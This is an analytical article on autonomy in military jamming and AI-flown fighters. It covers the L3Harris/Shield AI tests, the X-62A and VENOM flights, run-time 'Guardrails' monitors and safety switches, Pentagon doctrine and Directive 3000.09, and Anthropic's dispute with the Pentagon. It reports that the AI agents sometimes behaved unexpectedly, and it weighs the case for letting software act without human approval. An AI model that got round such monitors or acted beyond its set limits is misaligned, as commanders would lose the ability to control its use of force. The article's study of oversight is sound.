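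| Payload | A software-defined radio for listening, a communications relay, and the Green Wolf's jamming and detection equipment | Deceptor | Deceptor on several aircraft, and the Green Wolf's jamming and detection equipment |
| Scenario | Combine several aircraft's reports and carry out a mission despite the threats | Detect, locate and jam radio-frequency threats | Detect an unknown threat and get the following aircraft past it |
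| What the software decided | Where the safe zones were and how to manoeuvre | Unclear beyond detecting, locating and combining data | A new route for the following aircraft |
| What L3Harris claimed | Response to threats in real time "without human intervention" | Ability to "detect, locate and neutralize threats in real time" | Response to threats "without human intervention on a live flight test range" |

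Green Wolf is a launched effect, the US military's term for a small uncrewed aircraft that a larger aircraft or a vehicle launches toward the enemy. L3Harris makes it, and all three accounts come from the company.

The February test was a hardware-in-the-loop simulation. L3Harris said the test environment "replicated real-world conditions" but did not say which equipment was real and which was simulated. The two companies planned to fly later in the year with "actual radio frequency emitters".

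The aircraft flew about five months after the simulation. In July, Hivemind rerouted the aircraft following behind, which is harder than choosing a route for one aircraft because an error in the software's map would affect all of them. Christian Gutierrez of Shield AI said that Hivemind had shortened the time from sensing to decision, but gave no figure.

L3Harris doesn't describe the emitters in the July test. They were probably real, since that was the plan, but a recorded signal fed into a receiver would also fit the company's account. "Unknown" could mean that the signal was missing from the threat library, which would make the test an example of cognitive electronic warfare. It could also mean only that nobody had given the software the location of a radar it could recognise. The difference affects the safe zone, because the software can look up the missile range for a radar it has identified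 but has to assume one for an unfamiliar radar. L3Harris doesn't say what Hivemind assumed.

Rerouting is the only autonomous response that L3Harris specifies. The Green Wolf and Deceptor can both jam, but the company doesn't say that either did so in July, or that software made the decision to jam. Some press reports went further, including RBC-Ukraine's *Дрони почали ухвалювати рішення без людини* ("Drones have begun making decisions without a human"), which said that the drones detect and neutralise threats by themselves. The confusion is understandable, because L3Harris had used the word "neutralize" about DiSCO and Deceptor in April. But L3Harris didn't mention Hivemind in April, when it described the system jamming, and didn't mention jamming in July, when it described Hivemind making decisions.

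### Who authorised the jamming in April?

L3Harris says that in the Army experiment the system "executed RF jamming to neutralize those threats", but it doesn't say who authorised the jamming. Lauren Barnes, who heads the company's spectrum division, said that its work aims to "reduce operator burden". This suggests that operators still had a role, but she didn't describe it.

At least three arrangements would fit this account. An operator may have approved each proposed transmission. An officer may have approved certain frequencies or emitters beforehand and left the software to jam whatever matched. Or the software may have chosen both the target and the technique without needing approval.

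The second possibility, a form of delegated authority, seems the most likely, because American units already request permission to transmit in advance and the organisers of an experiment know what emitters they have brought. But unlike a fighter's self-protection jammer, these drones were apparently jamming on behalf of a wider force, and that kind of jamming has traditionally needed an officer's decision. Without a description of the approval step, the experiment is not evidence that software has taken over that decision.

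It is also unclear what "neutralize" meant. In an experiment, unlike in combat, the organisers can check directly whether the receiver still works, but L3Harris published no such measurement.

Deceptor appeared again at Project Convergence Capstone 6, an Army exercise at Fort Irwin in California. The announcement from L3Harris (2026) lists it among several products but gives no results for it. L3Harris never named the Army experiment it described in April, so it is unclear whether the two events are connected.

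### What L3Harris has not published

The July announcement leaves out most of what an engineer would ask first:

- **Flights and attempts.** L3Harris gives no number for either. One success after nine failures would fit the announcement as well as ten successes out of ten.
- **Emitters.** The company doesn't say how many there were, what types they were or whether they moved. Avoiding one radar that transmits continuously from a fixed position is much easier than avoiding three that take turns.
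- **Errors.** There are no figures for missed signals, wrong labels or errors in location. A safe zone depends on all three.
- **Interventions.** "Without human input" describes how the software chose the route. It doesn't tell us whether someone on the ground could stop the aircraft, or how often anyone did so in earlier attempts.
- **Interference.** L3Harris doesn't say whether anyone tried to jam the links between the aircraft, which an opponent would certainly do.
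- **A comparison.** A fixed rule such as "stay 20 kilometres from any radar" might have produced the same route.

Secrecy explains some of these gaps. Detection ranges and the names of the simulated radars would be useful to an adversary, but the number of flights would not be of much use. Press releases rarely contain such figures, so their absence doesn't suggest that the test went badly. If L3Harris's account is accurate, the July flight was a useful first step, because it established that two companies' programs can exchange data in the air and that one of them can change other aircraft's routes as a result. Barnes said that the flight showed "how quickly we can transform concepts into operational capability", but L3Harris reports no operational testing of the combined system.

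### AI dogfights with two pilots aboard

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) started with dogfights, close-range fights between two aircraft. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains this choice by comparison with human pilots, who must master basic dogfighting manoeuvres before going on to more complicated missions, such as suppressing air defences. Electronic warfare belongs largely to those later missions.

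The programme's test aircraft is the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. It made 21 test flights with AI agents between December 2022 and September 2023. The September flights included what the Defense Department called the first dogfights between an AI and a human pilot in real fighters. The team progressed from defensive to offensive manoeuvres and then to nose-to-nose passes. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That figure is probably their combined speed.

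Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the AI at any time with a safety switch that worked independently of it. Kohler (2024) reported for the Air Force, in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. His statement does not cover the other flights. The agents also had to obey training rules that human pilots follow, including collision avoidance, a clear line of fire and limits on the aircraft's manoeuvres.

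Colonel James Valpiani, who then led the Test Pilot School, defined trust in the AI as whether it achieved its objectives while complying with those norms. He acknowledged that the agents sometimes did things the team hadn't expected, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024).

Officials refused to say who won, citing national security. But a few months earlier, Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, had said that DARPA had briefed him on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He didn't make clear whether these were real flights or simulations.

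The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the flights did not all test the same software. The team could load changes while the aircraft waited to take off and switch between versions of an agent in the air. This is an excellent way to improve software quickly, but good results from earlier flights are weaker evidence about an agent that has changed since then.

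### Limits that the pilot could not break

In September 2024 the X-62A tested a program called Guardrails, which keeps an aircraft within set limits regardless of who or what is flying it. It is a run-time assurance monitor, and it uses a *control barrier function*. For a minimum altitude, let h be the aircraft's height above the limit. The rule is then

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

where k sets how early the program intervenes. If k is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres above the limit may descend at up to 100 metres per second. At 100 metres above it, the most it may do is 10 metres per second, and at the limit it may not descend at all. (These figures are only an illustration.) As the aircraft nears a limit, Guardrails blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller, so the pilot feels a gradual correction instead of a sudden takeover.

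During the tests, pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that Guardrails passed all 14 planned test conditions. A human was flying, so the result applies to the monitor, not to an AI agent. It is still one of the most useful results from the X-62A, because the team defined failure beforehand and then tried to cause it.

### Evading missiles and following live targets

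Two later projects came closer to the situation of the fighter and the missile battery. In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, on Have Remy, a project to develop agents that dodge missiles. The team trained the agents in simplified simulations with randomised conditions and then put them in the X-62A, Aerospace America reported. Randomising the conditions makes an agent less likely to rely on the details of one simulated missile.

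In the flights late that year, the pilots received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile and the AI evaded the simulated missile, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports that the students flew more than 100 test points. When an agent behaved oddly in flight, engineers reproduced the behavior in simulation and could have a correction ready within hours. Lockheed Martin calls the transfer from simulation to flight "robust" but gives no rate of successful evasions.

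In Have Remy, software chose a response to an air defence threat, but that response was a manoeuvre. The warning was also simulated, so the software didn't have to decide whether a faint or unfamiliar signal came from a missile radar.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, noted that the X-62A tests had not included real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, a project called HAVE HEAT addressed the first gap by equipping the X-62A with an infrared pod that tracked a real T-38 training jet by its heat. An AI agent used the data to steer into position for an attack. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to an Air Force announcement reported in DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026).

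Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful but doesn't say how many the team attempted or whether the T-38 tried to get away. A company vice president said that the AI had worked "aboard an operational combat aircraft". The X-62A is a research aircraft, the only one of its kind, though the pod is operational equipment. The flights provide little evidence about jamming, because radio jammers don't affect infrared sensors.

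A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another supplier's agent on the aircraft to test updated safety limits, meant to stop an agent from exceeding the bounds its operator has set. The Air Force hasn't reported how often the agent reached those limits.

### The VENOM F-16s

The Air Force has only one X-62A, so it has also converted six ordinary F-16s under a project called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model). The team ran simulations and ground tests from 2024. In June 2026 human pilots flew the modified aircraft to check that they were safe, and in July an AI agent took control in the air for the first time, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*.

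On that flight, the pilot took off, handed control to the AI and took it back for the landing, Aerospace America reported. The AI flew most of the time in between, with the pilot ready to step in, according to Svan (2026).

VENOM has several safeguards. A pilot is always in the cockpit and can change between human and AI control with one switch. The pilot can also start and stop individual algorithms, so an odd result from one need not end the test. According to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026), the added hardware is meant to stop the AI from taking the aircraft beyond its limits. The engineers left the F-16's core software unchanged, so a fault in the AI shouldn't affect the controls the pilot falls back on.

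The human on the loop here works in unusually good conditions. The pilot feels every movement of the aircraft, has trained for years to recognise a bad one and doesn't depend on a radio link that someone could jam. The supervisor of an uncrewed Green Wolf would have none of these advantages, and a mislabelled radar signal is much harder to notice than a wrong turn.

The Air Force calls the July tests successful but hasn't said how many flights there were, which manoeuvres the AI flew or whether a pilot had to take over. Valpiani, now a brigadier general and the DARPA manager in charge, said "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs and whether it deserves trust in real fighting, according to DARPA (2026). The Air Force also plans to run development and operational testing at the same time. This is common at Eglin, the Florida base where the aircraft fly, and it involves users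 early, but they may be evaluating software that engineers are still changing.

### Where the fighter tests meet electronic warfare

VENOM will supply the aircraft for DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR), which concerns combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. At those distances pilots rely mostly on sensors and data links, so electronic warfare is hard to leave out. The software will fly first on crewed F-16s and then on an uncrewed combat aircraft, according to DARPA's *AIR*. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, Valpiani's successor, said the next step would be to move from single aircraft to several at once, as Shephard Media's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* reported.

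BAE Systems received $4 million to build machine-learning models of existing sensors, weapons and electronic warfare systems for simulations in DARPA's AIR programme, according to Design & Development Today. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence* reported that DARPA also ordered $11.4 million of further work on battle management and sensor fusion from Systems & Technology Research, a Massachusetts company. If the models of jammers are too simple, agents will learn tactics that work only against simple jammers. ACE had a similar problem with dogfights. Its programme manager said that gaps remained between simulation and flight, even though engineers understand how aircraft fly far better than they understand an enemy's jamming.

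The X-62A may sooner reach the point where software chooses what to transmit as well as where to fly. The Air Force is fitting it with PhantomStrike, a radar with an electronically steered beam made by the American company RTX. When the service first asked industry about such a radar in 2024, it wanted software on the aircraft to be able to control the radar directly, including in experimental modes "inaccessible or unachievable by human use", according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). An opponent's threat library would have no entry for the resulting signals.

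## The case for letting software act without approval

A fighter's jammer can already respond by itself to a radar in its threat library. Some officials, analysts and companies want software to have more of this freedom for harder decisions, such as answering an unfamiliar signal, jamming on behalf of other aircraft or choosing where they fly. A commander would still set the goal, and a person might watch, but the software wouldn't wait for anyone. At its strongest, the case has five premises:

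1. Signals change faster than people can respond to them.
2. Jamming cuts the link between an aircraft and the person who would approve its actions.
3. One person cannot direct many aircraft at once.
4. Opponents will let their software act without approval, whatever the United States does.
5. Waiting for approval also costs lives.

If all five hold, a force that requires approval will lose aircraft and crews to one that doesn't, and will gain little safety.

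The claims about speed, links and numbers are factual, and tests could settle them. The claim about opponents is a forecast based partly on facts. The claim about lives is partly factual, because delay clearly can kill, but it supports the conclusion only if delay does more harm than the mistakes that approval would prevent. Deciding whether it does requires a judgement of risk.

### Speed, links and numbers

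The premise that human approval takes too long is sound for an aircraft under attack, which needs a response within seconds. It is weaker for an uncrewed aircraft that can circle outside missile range while someone reviews its route.

*Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, bases the argument for autonomy on the vulnerability of communication links. Today's uncrewed systems depend on a continuous connection to an operator, and most crash or drift off course if jamming, terrain or distance cuts it.

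Bondar and Mande also report that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone takes three to six people: pilots, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. At that rate, 100 drones would need 300 to 600 people. This is a strong argument for letting software fly and navigate, but a weaker one for dropping approval, because software could take over most of the other work while leaving the decision to attack to the commander. Even so, one commander would need 25 minutes to approve 100 drone strikes at 15 seconds each.

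### What opponents are doing

President Trump wrote in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he named no country and gave no example.

Bondar and Mande give more detail but are inconsistent. They write that nobody has fielded complete autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia has come closest with its V2U, but later that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The first claim is safer to rely on, especially since in their own account of a typical strike, a commander on each side makes the decision.

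The Ukrainian and Russian armies have both gone further in coordinating their drones. Ukraine's Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map, now combines data from drones, satellites and electronic warfare sensors. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. Such software can help people decide faster, but it doesn't show that either army has stopped requiring their approval.

CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes a Chinese strategy of disrupting American decision networks with cyber, electronic and long-range strikes. This supports the premise that communications links may be disrupted, but it is little evidence of how much China will delegate to its own software.

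These descriptions all come from American officials and analysts, who quote no official Ukrainian, Russian or Chinese argument for letting software act without approval. Bondar and Mande come closest when they report that Russian military theorists regard Delta as a clear Ukrainian advantage, which is a reason to want better command software.

### Weighing delay against error

Pete Hegseth heads the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War. In the department's January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what its users intend. Hegseth was writing about the adoption of military AI in general and gave no figures for either risk.

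Whether to require approval depends on how the losses caused by waiting compare with the harm from the mistakes an operator would catch. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in 100 encounters, waiting for approval leads to the loss of ten aircraft, while software acting alone makes four mistakes, such as jamming a friendly radio. A hurried operator might catch two of the four. Requiring approval would then prevent two mistakes but lose ten aircraft, so it is worthwhile only if an average mistake is worse than losing five aircraft.

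This is the best argument for the view because it compares the software with a real operator instead of a perfect one. But if waiting for approval leads to the loss of only one aircraft and the operator catches three mistakes, approval is worthwhile as long as each mistake would do more than a third of the harm of losing an aircraft.

### Who holds the view

Hegseth has acted on the argument mainly by speeding up development and purchasing. "Our major risk is risk-avoidance," he wrote in July 2025, according to Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*. His memos allowed commanders with the rank of colonel or captain to buy and test drones independently, and to test non-lethal autonomous drones in controlled environments.

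Hegseth went further in the January strategy, listing test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers" and setting up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. One of the strategy's projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, including the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

Trump's memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it, and calls for testing and verification. It also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons.

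Companies also make this case. In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (War on the Rocks, 2025), two executives of Scale AI, an American AI company, and a co-author wrote that agentic warfare "is here, whether we welcome it or not". The executives acknowledged that their company does substantial business with the Pentagon. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* calls on the Pentagon to rethink the balance between human judgment and machine speed at every level of command.

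L3Harris and Shield AI have made narrower claims. They advertised faster decisions and less work for operators but did not argue for removing the approval requirement. L3Harris does, however, clearly treat "without human intervention" as a selling point.

### A targeting doctrine in which AI starts the action

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to fire at. It did not announce the change or publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its report.

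A new chapter of official doctrine on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a person initiates each action (a human in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop). It adds that the speed of future warfare and opponents' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter presents this as a possible future need, and Bloomberg does not report that the doctrine authorises any particular system.

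The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for what happens in their area whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This need not contradict the doctrine, since the official described present practice and the chapter concerns the future. The assurance of human involvement also covers only "critical" decisions, and the department could treat a missile launch as critical and the jamming of a radar as routine. Bloomberg's account doesn't mention jamming, so it is unclear how either the doctrine or the official's assurance applies to electronic attack.

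### Project Agincourt and the planned command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026).

Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to prepare the command. Its leaders are Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior chief petty officer in the Navy SEALs. They are to bring together military operators, engineers and companies, and to move purchasing decisions closer to front-line units. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reported that Hegseth's lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt".

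Hegseth wants to use realistic exercises and, where possible, combat to determine which systems deserve expansion. In a letter of 19 October, West and Strasiser promised that "evidence will decide outcomes" but did not say when operational testing would begin, according to MeriTalk.

The project belongs to an office that Hegseth created in June through the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The office directs work on smaller uncrewed aircraft, counter-drone systems and software for autonomy and swarming, but not on the largest existing acquisition programmes. It has no authority over how forces use the systems in operations.

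The same office sets safety standards, oversees operational testing, decides when a system is ready for mass production and can halt its fielding. The office under pressure to field systems quickly is therefore also the one with the power to refuse. Hegseth's memo does not mention the separate Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.

In early December 2026, the Autonomous Warfare Command did not yet exist. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). West and Strasiser planned to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December and to have a nominee for commander by 7 January. They wrote that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't legislate.

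Accounts differ on how much the plan depends on Congress. Vincent reports that Congress must pass a law to authorise a new command of this kind. According to The National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate would have to confirm the commander and special budget powers might need legislation. A Senate bill would authorise a similar command with its own authority over operational testing.

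The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces with industry. That could put far more autonomous aircraft in the field, but it does not determine which actions their software may take without approval.

### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth applied the argument about delay most directly to defence against drones. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 requires approval authorities to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. Many counter-drone devices work by jamming, so units need permission to use the frequencies. The memo gave the department's chief information officer 30 days to review how units request spectrum and recommend a faster process.

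Other provisions shorten reviews or prevent officials from repeating them, according to ExecutiveGov. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester is expected to notify Hegseth's office. Officials are to grant interim approval when testing indicates low or manageable risk.

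The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. This limit is sensible for a jammer with fixed rules, but it would be harder to apply to software that keeps learning, because someone would have to decide when the software had changed enough to justify another review.

The memo also supports Project Spectrum Strike, AI-driven software that coordinates and authorises the government's use of radio frequencies, which automates approval instead of removing it. In its announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department said the memo leaves the rules for operational use unchanged, so it speeds up getting a jammer to a base but not the decision to switch it on.

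*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) compares Hegseth's corrected guidance, dated 5 November, with the original. The corrected copy no longer refers to a deputy general counsel for the unmanned-systems office, and it drops a line about coordinating a fielding review with that deputy. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates counter-drone work. The guidance still requires officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

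### Findings that would weaken the case

In February 2026, border officers at Fort Bliss, Texas, used a military laser to shoot down metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartel drones, according to *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. They had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration, which soon afterwards temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. This is only one case, and people rather than software made the mistake, but it shows how acting quickly can go wrong. Waiting to identify the balloons would have done no harm, and many such cases would change how the risk of delay compares with the risk of error.

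Software mistakes could also be worse than the hypothetical rate of four in 100 suggests. Operators tend to make different mistakes from one another, but if every aircraft carries the same classifier, one new radar mode could be misidentified by all of them on the same day. Tests that found such shared failures would undermine the comparison with a hurried operator.

The arguments about speed and communication links would be weaker if operators usually approved actions in time under realistic jamming. They would also be weaker if limits set before take-off covered nearly every encounter, because software would then rarely need to go beyond them. Evidence that Russian or Chinese systems still wait for approval, or perform badly when they don't, would weaken the argument from competition.

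Much of the delay that Hegseth has targeted is administrative. His counter-drone memo aims to cut one approval process for equipment from months to days or weeks, and the department can do that without changing who approves a jamming signal in flight. To justify letting software act without approval, the department would need to show how often aircraft or crews are lost because a person took too long to approve an action.

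## The case for delegation within tested limits

A commander can get much of the speed of autonomous software while still restricting it, by deciding before take-off what it may do. On this view, software may act alone only within limits that someone has stated in advance and that tests have shown it keeps to. Outside those limits, it refers the decision to a person or does nothing. People who hold this view judge software by whether it does what the commander intended, and see no special value in human approval of each action. Because tests can provide evidence of whether software meets that standard, they may accept more autonomy next year than they do now.

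### A set of mission permissions

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft has to cover the two fighters while they pass the missile battery. The commander might give its software the following permissions (the figures are invented).

| Limit | What the software may do | How it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Fly inside a box of 40 by 40 kilometres and jam only toward the north-east, away from the port | Position and antenna direction |
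| Time | Jam between 0200 and 0300, for at most 20 seconds before pausing to listen | Clock |
| Frequency | Jam between 9.2 and 9.4 gigahertz, except on taboo, protected or guarded frequencies | Comparison with a list |
| Type of target | Jam the battery's model of tracking radar, and only while it tracks a friendly aircraft | Classifier, with at least 95 percent confidence |
| Effect | Transmit noise at up to one kilowatt, but create no false aircraft | Transmitter settings |
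| Anything else | Ask the operator, and stay silent if no answer comes within three seconds | Data link and clock |

At 0215 the tracking radar comes on at 9.3 gigahertz and holds its beam on a fighter. The signal meets every condition, so the jamming aircraft starts transmitting at once. If the radar crew then switches to the wartime mode at 9.6 gigahertz, the software must request human approval. If the link is down, it stops jamming, and the fighter has only its own jamming pod for protection. Jamming also stops at 0300, even if the fighters are running late, unless the commander added an exception in advance.

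A boundary on the map limits where the aircraft flies, but its jamming reaches beyond it. A harbour radar 80 kilometres away, directly behind a battery at 40 kilometres, receives a quarter as much power per square metre as the battery. At 5,000 metres, the jammer has a line of sight to the ground out to about 290 kilometres. The commander therefore has to limit the jamming's direction and power as well as the aircraft's position.

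The type of target is the hardest limit to enforce because the software must first recognise the target. Suppose the classifier mistakes one harmless radar in 200 for the battery's, and 20 harmless radars are within range. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 9.5 percent chance that it misidentifies at least one. If the frequency limit rules out 17 of the 20, the chance falls to 1.5 percent. The remaining three might be ships' navigation radars, many of which transmit close to 9.4 gigahertz, and jamming them at night near a port could cause a collision.

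A separate monitor can enforce the limits on place, time, frequency and power, much as Guardrails kept the X-62A above its minimum altitude. It can enforce a limit on target type only if it has an independent way to identify the radar. A sensible test programme would therefore spend most of its effort on the classifier and include many ships.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, is the main written form of this view. Under its definition, an *autonomous weapon system* can "select and engage targets" on its own after someone has switched it on. A system still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A *semi-autonomous* system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank targets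 and decide when to fire, as long as the operator still chooses the targets.

A "specific target group" means something like one particular flight of aircraft. The directive says that a type of target, such as a model of tank, doesn't qualify. The permission above to jam any radar of one model therefore makes the jammer autonomous under these definitions, assuming that a jammer is a weapon. It would be semi-autonomous if the commander had picked out one battery at a known location.

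Both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". It doesn't require a human in the loop, and could hardly do so, because it defines weapons that engage without further input and provides a route to approve them. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the limits and deciding to launch. The system must finish its engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The last row of the table applies the same rule to jamming. The directive also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which could include frequency, though it doesn't mention frequency by name.

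Three senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The first review covers the design and the plans for testing. The second requires results, including a demonstration that operators can exercise judgment with the finished system, and a completed legal review.

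An approved system must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The second approval is for fielding, which means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so the flights that L3Harris announced in 2026 would not by themselves have needed it.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, aircraft or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Another exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which may well include most jamming. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any other system in cases of urgent military need.

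On paper, the testing requirement applies however the department buys the weapon and whether or not the senior review applies. Testers must check that the system works as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and they must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, so a test without electronic interference would not satisfy the requirement. Changes made after the first operational tests need testing too. For AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software on new data.

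The directive sets no acceptable error rate. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. Two officials could therefore read the same test results and honestly disagree about whether a system passes.

British policy is close to this. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be either real-time supervision or control through limits on how the system operates. Britain thus says explicitly that setting the limits can itself be the human involvement, which the American directive only implies. The ministry's later directive on dependable AI in defence, JSP 936 (2024), covers governance and assurance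 throughout a system's life.

### The update ordered in June 2026

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The directive's future is uncertain because the update's stated aim, to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, would fit either stricter or looser rules.

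No revised directive seemed to be public by early December, three months after the deadline. The department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules could be secret. Unless an unpublished replacement exists, the 2023 text still applies.

Outside readers disagreed about what to expect from the memorandum. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) said it could "herald a major change in autonomous warfighting policy". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, titled its article *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) makes a narrower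 proposal to update the definitions because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which could cause trouble for software with limits. For the jammer above, this might mean continuing to jam when the radar moves to 9.6 gigahertz, or reliably noticing the change and stopping. A tester would need to know which. The memorandum ordered standard testing methods for national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. These could settle the matter, but White House officials must review them before any publication.

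### Anthropic's argument from reliability

The best-known version of the reliability argument comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive wrote that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026).

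He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that partly autonomous ones, like those in Ukraine, are already vital. But he objected that current models would endanger American troops and civilians, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. He also wrote that, without proper oversight, these weapons can't exercise the judgment of trained soldiers. He said that Anthropic offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable and that the department did not accept.

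The statement contains no error rates or threshold for acceptable reliability. It also concerns large general-purpose models. A small classifier trained on radar pulses is a very different program, and might be better or worse at its job than Claude would be at choosing targets.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, answered by calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), but this doesn't address reliability. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, explained the government's position more usefully, saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. The two sides mostly disagreed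 about who decides when a system is good enough. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials decide and a supplier has no veto, though it may know more than they do about how its model fails.

The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes Michael as saying in November that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are far broader than Amodei's two exceptions, and he wrote that the department was already using Claude for operational planning. Their public statements don't resolve the disagreement. If Michael is right, the terms might exclude even software that only helps staff prevent friendly jammers from interfering with friendly radios.

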